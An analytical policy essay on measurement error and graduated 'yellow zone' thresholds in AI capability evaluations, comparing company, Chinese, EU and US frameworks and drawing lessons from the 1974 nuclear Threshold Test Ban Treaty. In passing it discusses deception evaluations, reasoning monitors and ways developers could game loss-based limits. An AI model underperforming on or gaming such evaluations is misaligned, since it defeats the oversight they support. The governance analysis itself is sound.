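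The regulator could also narrow the zone by defining the threshold relative to an older model. It could test both models on the same tasks and impose obligations if the new one did better. METR notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors than separate estimates, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. METR still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best, so this rule would need a yellow zone too.

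The widths in the table allow mainly for random error. The British and American reading scores differ by 9.4 points, so covering systematic error too would require a much wider zone, and even more models would then be yellow. It would be better to set a minimum standard for elicitation and have a second team check the setup before anyone interprets the score.

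## Bands in current AI laws, company frameworks and proposals

Some AI developers and lawmakers already use parts of a graduated scheme, but they rarely base those parts on measurement error. The closest match is a Chinese framework with green, yellow and red zones. Western companies have warning levels below their capability thresholds, and European law lets developers contest the classification of their models that exceed a compute cutoff.

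### Three zones in the Shanghai framework

The yellow zone began as a "yellow line", which *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed as a warning that an AI system's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level. Models below the line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous safety measures. A "red line" stands for an outcome that nobody should tolerate.

Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and the social enterprise Concordia AI built a voluntary risk framework on these two lines. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses it to sort 18 models into zones. Developers may deploy a green model routinely if they keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, developers should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk enough.

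*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the yellow-zone measures in the framework's second edition. Under these measures, developers check who their users are, restrict the model's inputs and outputs, and oversee where and how customers deploy it. These are real interim duties, and a developer could scale most of them up or down.

### Yellow lines for hacking and biology

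For hacking, Shanghai AI Lab set a yellow line on each of two tests. It used a safety score, which is one minus the test score, so models that are better at hacking score lower. On Cybench, a model enters the yellow zone when it solves more than 16 of the 40 challenges (a safety score below 0.6). On PACEbench, which simulates attacks on realistic networks, the yellow zone begins below a safety score of 0.5. The lab chose both figures in light of its own test results and called them a preliminary reference.

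The red line for hacking represents the ability to cause real-world destruction through cyber attacks. It has no score because the lab considers current tests too unrealistic to measure that ability. The lab wants security experts to make the final judgement. The yellow zone therefore has a measurable boundary only with the green zone, so its width is unknown.

DeepSeek-R1 did best on Cybench, solving 10 challenges for a safety score of 0.75. The testers ran each challenge once. A model with a true rate of 40%, exactly on the yellow line, would solve 10 or fewer about 3.5% of the time, so random error alone probably did not hide a crossing. Weak elicitation could have hidden one, since the testers cut off each run after 30 messages. The lab reports in its summary that no model crossed the line, but in its chapter on hacking it concedes that it cannot rule out a crossing and recommends extra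 safeguards for models "approaching or exceeding" the line. It doesn't define how close a model must come to count as approaching.

For biology, the lab used human experts as its baseline. One yellow line concerns the ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Experts answered 38.4% of the questions correctly on one test and 79% on another, so their error rates were 61.6% and 21%. The yellow line is the average of these error rates, 41.3%, and a model crosses it when its own error rate is lower.

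The yellow line for hazardous biological knowledge combines four numbers. Experts had an error rate of 39.5% on questions about hazardous biology, and the lab assumed that they would have one of 20% in predicting whether proteins are toxic. To these it added the share of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse, which it set at 80% on each of two further tests:

(39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 4 ≈ 55%

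A model that scores below 55% enters the yellow zone. Because the formula combines ability with safeguards, a model can make up for greater knowledge by refusing more requests. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 83% of the questions about hazardous biology correctly, compared with 60.5% for the experts. But it also refused most harmful requests, so its score is about 56.5%, on the green side. OpenAI's o4-mini scores 49%. A capability threshold would be better without refusals, because they show how well the safeguards work today, and people who want to misuse a model will look for ways around those safeguards.

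### Where the models landed

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab put none of the 18 models it evaluated in a red zone. All were green for hacking and for uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and for deception, but several reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion. In conversations with human volunteers, the most persuasive model moved opinions in the intended direction 63% of the time, and the least persuasive 41%.

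For biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most models were yellow. A yellow zone is meant to cover unclear cases, but it can also be unclear whether a model belongs in the zone, and the framework has no firm rule for this. The natural default is to treat such a model as yellow, since the interim duties are lighter than full obligations and applying them by mistake does less harm.

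*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 newer models but left the column of zones out of its overview table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest PACEbench score, 0.335, which is equivalent to a safety score of 0.665, on the green side of 0.5. But the benchmark had grown from 15 scenarios to 32 in the meantime, so a score of 0.5 may no longer mark the same level of ability.

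The larger benchmark is also coarse. Three tasks that involve getting past an up-to-date firewall make up a fifth of the total score, so solving one of them adds 0.067 to a model's score. Liu and colleagues report in their results table that three models each solved one of these tasks, but write in the text that no model did. A difference of that size could change the zone of a model that scores near a yellow line. A framework with numerical lines needs a rule for resetting them whenever the test changes.

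### Zones for models that nobody can recall

The yellow-zone measures depend on the developer controlling access to its model. The developer loses that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model, run it privately and train away its safeguards. Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore moved the interim duties to the period before release.

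In their version, a developer may publish the weights of a green model, with documentation and whatever monitoring is still possible. A model is green only if its risk would be acceptable even with its safeguards removed. The developer restricts or staggers the release of a yellow model, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or by offering the model through its own servers while it decides whether to publish the weights. The developer withholds a red model until a new evaluation. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more users got access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

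Tse and colleagues also want lower boundaries for open models than for closed ones. They want developers to measure the most that a well-equipped attacker could get out of the weights through further training, instead of testing the model as released. This fits the earlier calculation, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A developer that misjudges a closed model can restrict it later, but nobody can recall published weights, so a miss does more harm and the whole yellow zone should move down. Tse and colleagues don't say how far, and leave the boundary to an overall judgement of where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can absorb the harm.

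Their retest rule is more specific. A developer should retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the training method, the model's design, its tools or the form of release. An unclear score doesn't trigger a retest, so a model close to a boundary gets no extra testing without such a change.

Leaving a zone also works differently for open models. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only warn others and help them defend themselves. But the boundary may rise over time, because society can tolerate more capable open models as defences improve. Tse and colleagues think scrutiny by outside users may also justify higher thresholds.

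### Early warnings in company frameworks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "buffers between evaluations and thresholds" among the points on which company frameworks differ. Some companies have no threshold to which a buffer could apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine contained capability thresholds and nine specified how often the company would evaluate its models.

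Since 2024, Google DeepMind's framework has included early-warning tests with an "alert threshold", set low enough to flag a model that might reach the capability threshold before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks but not the capability threshold, and Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. The range between the two thresholds is effectively a yellow zone in which the interim duty is to prepare.

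In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic set specific numbers for the same idea. It planned to test whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold since the last test. It aimed for a safety buffer of sixfold growth, so that a model that passed one test would not become dangerous before the next.

Both buffers allow for progress between tests, whereas a zone based on standard errors allows for error in a single test. An alert threshold needs to allow for both. On Epoch AI's index, for example, the record rises by about 3.5 points between quarterly tests, and random error requires a margin of about 3.2 points. Together, these would put the alert threshold almost seven points below the capability threshold. It would need to be lower still to allow for weak elicitation.

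OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two capability levels, High and Critical, and Anterola and colleagues quote the definitions of both for hacking. A High model could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. A Critical model could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. Having two levels makes the duties more gradual, but each level still has a sharp boundary.

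OpenAI's framework does contain a form of retest. The company first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds". Reaching one suggests that a model may have reached a capability level. More expensive "deep dives", such as trials with human participants, can then check the result. Because the second test is a different kind of test, it may also catch systematic error in the first.

A buffer also needs a threshold, and companies can withdraw one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed automated destructive cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but left the exact threshold undecided. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category without ever setting the threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but its policy no longer ties any particular test result to a duty.

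### Safeguards without a confirmed crossing

In May 2025 Anthropic treated an unclear result as if its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a capability threshold. Its policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections included filters against dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had ruled out this level of capability for every earlier model. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 reached it, but it switched the protections on when it released the model because it could no longer rule it out.

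The policy then in force required this choice, because Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In product inspection, this is called guarded acceptance, and here it put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic could therefore lift the protections if it got better evidence about the same model.

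Two months later, OpenAI similarly decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Shanghai AI Lab cited both decisions as a sign that dangerous abilities were developing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Precautionary activation is easy to administer because the company needs no separate list of interim duties, and it protects the public while the tests continue. But all the duties still start at once, only at a lower capability level, where the company can no longer rule out danger. That level depends on how good the tests are. A company with vague tests would have to apply the safeguards to many harmless models, which gives it a good reason to improve the tests but also tempts it to declare a model safe too early. In both cases the company itself decided what it could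 rule out.

### The European presumption and safety margins

The EU AI Act's cutoff of 10²⁵ training operations creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the cutoff or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

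The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The cutoff therefore mainly determines who has the burden of proof. The developer must show that a model above it is harmless enough to be exempted, while the Commission must show that a model below it is capable enough to be designated. This makes the cutoff less abrupt without adding a yellow zone, since a model at 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations can still come under the full duties and one at 1.1 × 10²⁵ can avoid them.

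A developer whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. The Digital Services Act also slows exit with a waiting period, but here the end of the period only allows the developer to make a request. The rules set no lower score at which the obligations end, and the amount of compute used to train a model can never fall.

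The Act's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, comes closer to a yellow zone. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares company frameworks with one of the Code's central requirements, that developers adopt clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and explain how they use these to decide whether to accept a risk.

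The Code also calls for a safety margin that allows for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment, errors in the assessment (such as weak elicitation), and safeguards that people evade or disable. The margin therefore covers systematic error, unlike a guard band based on standard errors. The Code gives no figure or formula, so each developer sets the size of its own margin.

A developer could state each part of its margin separately to avoid the kind of confusion that arose over the first conformity factor for cars. For example, it might allow eight points because better tools have typically raised its test scores by that much, and three points for the progress it expects before the next test. A reviewer could then challenge either number, and the developer could reduce the eight points as its elicitation improved.

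California and New York let companies design their own thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it expressly allows several tiers. New York's law is similar. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law requires a middle zone or a retest of unclear results. But California can penalise large developers that do not follow their own frameworks, so a developer that publishes a yellow zone may face a penalty for ignoring it.

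### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text (lower is better). *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities to appear roughly between 0.70 and 0.68. If the logarithm is natural, the model gives the right token a probability of about 50% on (geometric) average at 0.70 and about 51% at 0.68.

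That window is a forecast of when new abilities will emerge, though it looks like a yellow zone. Pachocki attaches something like interim duties to it. He says that by the time anyone first uses models in this range, developers should have agreed on how to evaluate them, how to attack each other's arguments that the models are safe, and what to disclose.

His common limits are a separate step. Developers would commit not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow, and each limit would still be a single cutoff. Developers would bear the burden of proof, and would get past each limit by improving oversight rather than by lowering a score.

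Random error would hardly affect this measure. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, a test on a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.0015, less than a tenth of the width of Pachocki's window. Systematic differences between companies are much larger. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second model appears to be far beyond the limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and several OpenAI-linked commentators replied that such an adjustment was easy.

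Kaplan's reply for Anthropic in December was also about comparability. He added that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would push developers to put more of their effort into that stage. A model could then become much more dangerous while staying within the limit.

In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, the AI policy analyst Zach Stein-Perlman shares Kaplan's worry about gaming, because a developer could probably worsen a model's predictions while barely reducing its useful ability. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate, unless a developer deliberately spoils the predictions on a known set of texts. Secret test texts would make that harder, but they would not help with reinforcement learning. A loss limit would therefore also need a capability test, which would be noisy.

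Stein-Perlman also objects to the exit rule because he doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, or will find out soon. If he is right, developers would either stop at the first limit indefinitely or come under pressure to accept a weak milestone. He would rather cap computing power or delay deployment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed combining the two kinds of measure by adjusting compute duties to measured capability. For instance, if developers learned to reach the same capability with a third of the compute, a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 3 × 10²⁵. The cutoff would stay easy to check, but noise in the capability tests would affect where it was set. If the true compute saving could be anywhere from a half to four fifths, the right cutoff could be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ down to 2 × 10²⁵. Developers choose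 their compute months ahead, so a regulator would have to fix the cutoff for a period and revise it on dates announced in advance.

### A common floor for all companies

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that apply to every company and a shared way of measuring them. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. This is meant to keep competitors from gaining an advantage through vague or lenient thresholds, and to let outsiders check whether a model has crossed one.

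For misuse, their common unit is expected harm. They multiply the number of attempted attacks a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, and compare the results with and without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $2 million of damage with each success, for a total of $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the total rises to $240 million, so the model adds $140 million of damage a year.

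Another multiplier adjusts for how the model is released. It is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. With multipliers of 0.5 and 2, the same model would add $70 million of harm under restricted access and $280 million with open weights. A floor of $100 million would apply to the open version but not the restricted one. The multiplier quantifies the lower boundaries that Tse and colleagues recommend for open models.

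The inputs to expected-harm estimates are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for the world's annual cybercrime losses without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other cyber inputs as illustrative assumptions. If a model added 0.1% to those losses, the extra harm would range from $100 million to $1 billion a year across that interval. A yellow zone that covered this uncertainty would span a factor of ten even if the capability test were perfect. Expected harm is therefore more useful for deciding roughly where a capability threshold belongs than for classifying a particular model.

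The three domains in the proposal are not equally ready for a floor. For cyber attacks, a shared floor looks feasible because OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but no other company in the comparison has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to defend any number, but their work identifies the studies needed to set one.

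For automated AI research, they propose a floor based on the pace of progress. An evaluator establishes the normal trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. Measurement error delays detection. If the pace on Epoch AI's index doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. The typical error in the difference between two scores is about 2.8 points, if their errors are independent. After six months the gap would be seven points, which is much harder to explain by chance. A regulator that waited for clear proof would therefore learn of the acceleration about half a year late, so this floor needs a warning level more than most.

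### The parts side by side

The table compares these schemes. A dash means that the scheme has no established rule for that part.

| Scheme | Zones or levels | Source of the width | Retest rule | Interim duties | Burden of proof | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework | Green, yellow, red | Expert scores or test results on the green side only | — | Stronger safeguards, controlled deployment | — | Risk reduced enough |
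| Open-weight version | Green, yellow, red | Overall judgement | After a material change | Staged or restricted release | Developer | None once the weights are public |
| Google DeepMind | Alert level below each threshold | Progress before the next test | Regular testing | Preparing safeguards | — | — |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Threshold, plus results that cannot exclude it | Whatever tests cannot rule out | Further evaluation | Full safeguards | Developer | Later tests rule the threshold out |
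| OpenAI, 2025 | High and Critical | — | Deeper tests after an indicative score | — | — | — |
| EU AI Act | One compute cutoff, open to challenge | — | Reassessment on request after six months | Notification | Developer above the cutoff, Commission below it | Successful challenge or reassessment |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers with a safety margin | Later progress, assessment errors, failing safeguards | Tests at set trigger points | — | Developer | — |
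| California and New York | Chosen by each company | — | — | — | — | — |
| Pachocki's limits | Successive limits | — | — | Shared evaluation norms | Developers | Milestone in oversight |
| Harmonised floors | One floor per risk | — | Shared procedure, open to audit | — | — | — |

The width column has entries for five of the ten schemes, but none of those widths is calculated from a test's error rate, as the Basel Committee's was for banks in 1996. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could most easily add this calculation because they already have warning scores. They could publish how often a model with a given true ability would score above or below them.

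A developer may have to retest after a change, a warning or six months, but no scheme in the table specifies how to combine the new result with the old one. A company that gets two conflicting scores can therefore choose which one to rely on.

No scheme sets a lower score for exit than for entry. Where obligations can end, they end because of new evidence, better safeguards or a successful challenge. That suits fixed models whose abilities never decline, but it doesn't settle what happens when a slightly weaker successor scores just below the line. Only the two Chinese frameworks describe interim restrictions on use that are lighter than the full obligations, and both let the developer decide when its model counts as yellow.

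## A noisy limit between states, from nuclear tests to AI

Two rival states can't decide what a noisy measurement means the way a single regulator can, because each has its own measurements and neither has to accept the other's. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. They agreed to tolerate small accidental breaches, but American officials still spent years accusing the Soviet Union of cheating, and the measurements could not establish whether it had.

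### The 150-kiloton limit

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, expressed in kilotons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft writes that he and the other negotiators wrote a complete treaty in Moscow in five weeks. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev adds, in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), that they had to leave the limit blank. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev settled on 150 kilotons at their summit and signed the treaty on 3 July 1974. Both countries had tested many larger weapons, so the limit was a real constraint.

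The US Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) had instead proposed a limit at seismic magnitude 5.8, which measures the shaking rather than the explosion. This would have avoided converting magnitudes into yields, but it would have allowed bigger bombs in rock that absorbs more of the shaking. Negotiators of an AI limit would face a similar choice between a score on a named test and a description of a dangerous ability. The score would leave less to argue about but would measure the danger less directly.

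### A factor of two

American seismologists estimated Soviet yields from waves that travelled thousands of kilometres through the Earth. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 Office of Technology Assessment report to Congress, discusses the factor-of-two uncertainty usually quoted for these estimates. If the estimate was 150 kilotons, there was a 95% chance that the true yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about a 50% chance that it was between 118 and 190.

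Some of this error was random, and some was systematic. Seismologists had derived the relationship between magnitude and yield from American and French tests and calibrated it for the Nevada test site. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one of the same yield unless seismologists applied the right correction.

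Random error does little to help a state cheat, because the state can't know in advance whether the error will make a test look smaller or larger. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and that two such tests had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of both being measured that low. A state could exploit a systematic error, but only if the other side's estimates were too low, and in this case they were too high.

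### "One or two slight, unintended breaches"

Weapon designers could not predict yields exactly either. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet side raised the idea of an understanding about "mistakes" in the spring of 1974. The two governments eventually agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

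Iklé (1976), head of the US arms control agency, called the October 1974 oral understanding "too loose" in his memo *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. He expected it to make compliance hard to monitor, and he wanted tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment. The White House kept the understanding without defining its most important word. Scowcroft, in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, instructed the American ambassador not to commit the United States to any size of permissible breach. The United States would review each breach to check whether it was part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit. American designers could still aim for the full 150 kilotons, which made occasional accidental breaches likely.

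Under the tolerance, a small accidental breach would lead to consultations instead of a charge of violation. But the tolerance did not define "slight" or specify how one side could show that a breach was unintended.

The allowance also covered errors in predicting yields, not errors in measuring them. If a state carried out ten tests a year at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about five would measure above it by chance, so an allowance of two breaches a year could not sensibly apply to measurements. Some of these overestimates would be large. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that, with measurement uncertainty of a factor of two, there was a 92% chance that at least one of 20 tests at 150 kilotons would measure 225 or more.

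### The accusations of cheating

The first doubts arose within weeks of the treaty's submission to the Senate. In August 1976 Scowcroft told President Ford in *Recent Soviet Nuclear Tests* that two Soviet explosions in July might have exceeded 150 kilotons. The estimate for one depended on whether it had taken place in hard rock or in looser sediment one or two kilometres away. A final estimate would take several weeks, and in some cases the seismic tapes had taken 60 days to arrive.

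As a remedy, the treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of some past tests, so that both could calibrate their estimates. But this exchange would begin only after ratification, which did not happen until 1990. From 1976 both sides said they would observe the limit, so they had a threshold without the data needed to check it.

Newspaper columns and papers such as the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviets of cheating. In December 1985 President Reagan reported that the Soviet Union had "likely violated" the treaty, and he quoted that finding in a March 1987 report (Reagan Library, 1987). Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that six agencies split three to three on the evidence and that Reagan broke the tie.

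The best evidence suggested that the Soviet Union was complying with the limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above 150 kilotons, but the Office of Technology Assessment's report found about as many such estimates for American tests using the same methods. Statistical studies of the Soviet tests found a pattern consistent with compliance. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the accusations to a failure to account properly for differences between the test sites. Hafemeister agrees that the official correction for these differences was much too small.

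The American government had also changed how much uncertainty it would accept. In 1974 it considered a factor of two adequate. By the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for a new method it favoured, and many people suspected that it had chosen the standard to fit the method.

### Better measurement in 1990

The new method, CORRTEX, measures an explosion from close by. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up at a speed that indicates the yield. In 1988 each country let the other measure one explosion at its test site. These measurements supported a larger correction for the Kazakh rock, and in 1990 President Bush withdrew the charge of a likely violation.

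A new protocol made such access routine, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The other side could inspect the site of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and could measure the shock wave directly if the planned yield was above 50. The range from 35 to 150 kilotons resembled a very wide yellow zone, in which tests were legal but brought extra scrutiny. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), starting so low meant that the Soviet Union would have to make an illegal test look like one of about 35 kilotons, instead of one just under 150, to hide it from inspectors. An AI agreement could likewise begin joint testing far below its capability threshold.

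Better instruments did not settle every question about the past. The committee ruled out major Soviet violations, but it could not tell whether the Soviets had complied fully or breached the limit slightly a few times. It thought this uncertainty was enough to justify negotiating the stricter protocol. Ifft, writing long after the Soviet Union had collapsed, still did not know whether the Soviets had ever exceeded the limit. More recent disputes concern other duties. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes a 2020 State Department report that questioned whether Russia was meeting its duty under the treaty to give notice of tests.

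### An invented protocol for an AI threshold

In 2026 several writers proposed limits on AI that would bind both the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, and in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit it. A capability threshold in such an agreement would need rules for conflicting measurements. The following invented example shows what those rules must cover.

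Suppose a treaty sets a cutoff of 50%. An international inspectorate and the state that hosts the developer each give the same model 200 fresh tasks, using an agreed setup. The model scores 53% on the inspectorate's tasks and 47% on the host's. Under a single cutoff, each side would have a test that supported its own position.

Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of 5.0 points. The six-point gap is 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. Both scores are inside the conventional yellow zone of about 44% to 56%, and their average is exactly 50%.

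The two sides then run a joint retest of 600 fresh tasks, and the model solves 54% of them. Over all 1,000 tasks, its score is 52.4%. The yellow zone has narrowed to between about 47.4% and 52.6%, but the score is still inside it. Three more solved tasks would have made the result red.

Noise could explain the first disagreement, but it may not have caused it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two setups, as each side ran them, is −4 to 16 points. The two sides could look for a systematic difference by running both setups on a reference model, much as the nuclear powers calibrated their test sites. This would show whether one setup elicits more ability than the other, but not how much ability both miss.

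### What the text must fix in advance

The pooling rule alone can decide the case. The table applies four possible rules to the same results.

| Results that count | Tasks | Score | Yellow zone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint retest only | 600 | 54.0% | 46.6–53.4% | Red |
| Inspectorate's test and joint retest | 800 | 53.8% | 47.1–52.9% | Red |
| Host's test and joint retest | 800 | 52.3% | 47.1–52.9% | Yellow |
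| All three | 1,000 | 52.4% | 47.4–52.6% | Yellow |

Once the scores are known, the inspectorate will prefer one of the first two rules and the host one of the last two. Pooling all the results uses the most data but rewards a host that elicits weakly in its own test. If the host had scored 40% instead of 47%, the pooled score would have been 51.0%. The text should therefore count a national test only if the other side could observe it, or rely on the joint retest alone.

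The number of retests matters for the same reason. If another 600 tasks also gave 52.4%, the zone would shrink to between about 47.9% and 52.1%, and the model would be red. The inspectorate would want that extra test and the host would not, so they are unlikely to agree on it once they have seen the first result.

Checking the data repeatedly also raises the error rate, as it does for a single regulator. If the two sides check the pooled score after 400 tasks and again after 1,000, a model at exactly 50% has about an 8% chance of a red result instead of 5%. With three more retests of 600 tasks each, the chance would be roughly 14%. To keep the total at 5% with two checks, the treaty would have to set the final edges at about 47% and 53%.

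The text also needs a deadline. In 1976, waiting 60 days for seismic tapes was an inconvenience, because the test was over and nobody could use the same bomb again. An AI model, however, stays in use while the two sides argue about it. At the recent pace of new releases, the model might be outdated by the end of a 60-day dispute.

Interim duties need as much detail as the full obligations. The host might have to keep the weights in a secure facility, limit access to named testers, and stop using the model to develop its successors. If the host made only a vague promise of restraint, the two sides would have a second dispute about whether it was keeping that promise.

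The exit boundary has to specify a minimum number of tasks as well as a score. A score of 45% falls in the yellow zone on 200 tasks but in the green zone on 1,000. If obligations could end after a small test, a host could request one whenever it released a new version and hope for a lucky score. A reasonable rule would require a pooled score below 47.4% on at least 1,000 tasks, with elicitation at least as strong as before.

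Finally, the two sides should agree on how to review the width of the zone. The United States tightened its standard for yield estimates from a factor of two to a factor of 1.3 without a prior rule for changing it, which made the new demand look political. An AI agreement could require the inspectorate to recalculate the width each year from repeated tests of reference models, and apply the new width only to future cases. The agreement should also specify who may approve changes. The 1990 protocol let a joint commission change technical provisions, and the Senate committee worried that the commission could weaken essential ones without the Senate's consent.

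Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 a single number described the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban. A yellow zone adds numbers to negotiate, as the European emissions margin did, but negotiators can settle them before either side knows which will favour it in a particular case.

### Who loses when doubt remains

The treaty needs a default for scores that are still yellow at the deadline. The table compares three defaults on a single test of 1,000 tasks, for one model slightly below the threshold and one slightly above it.

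| Default for a yellow score | 48% model gets full obligations (false alarm) | 52% model escapes them (miss) |
|---|---|---|
| Full obligations | 66% | 0.2% |
| No obligations | 0.2% | 66% |
| Whichever side of 50% the score is on | 11% | 10% |

Doubt could count against the developer, as in an exit rule, because a miss may do irreversible harm and the developer knows its model best. Its government also controls the inspectors' access to the model. In the invented case, the "unresolved" score of 52.4% on 1,000 tasks would mean a 94% chance that the model was above the threshold, if every true rate seemed equally likely beforehand and the test had no bias. Full obligations would then have the lower expected loss even if a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss.

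States have reasons to want the burden of proof on the inspectorate instead. They may refuse to join a treaty that can halt a valuable project on unclear evidence, especially if they suspect that rivals influence the inspectors. The 94% also depends on the test having no bias. If a scoring fault had added three points, the corrected score would be 49.4%. The American charge against the Soviet Union rested on a similar uncorrected error, and a default against the tested state would have penalized the Soviet Union for an error caused by the geology of Kazakhstan. Bank supervisors can put the burden of proof on a bank because they have authority over it, but no one has similar authority over both great powers.

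A treaty could combine the two positions. Interim duties would apply throughout the yellow zone, and full obligations would apply if the pooled score was 50% or above at the deadline. States might accept this more readily than a presumption of danger, and it misses far fewer dangerous models than a presumption of innocence. For abilities that could cause mass deaths, a miss rate of 10% is still high, so the stricter default is easier to justify. In either case, the same default should apply to every state, but a country that is ahead in AI will be the host more often and will probably press for a lenient default.

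### Delay as a weapon

Either side could exploit the time a retest takes. The host might stall while its developer uses the model to build a better one. The other side might dispute a harmless model to hold the host back while its own laboratories catch up. Worries about rivals already shape the debate on slowing AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one country alone does not work, and discusses ways for the two countries to verify a joint slowdown.

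Strict interim duties can discourage the first kind of stalling. If the host cannot release the model or use it for AI research until the case is closed, it gains little by waiting and has a reason to cooperate with the retest. But the stricter the duties, the more the other side gains from raising a false dispute. The treaty could limit this by capping the number of challenges each side may bring and by letting the interim duties lapse if the inspectorate causes the delay.

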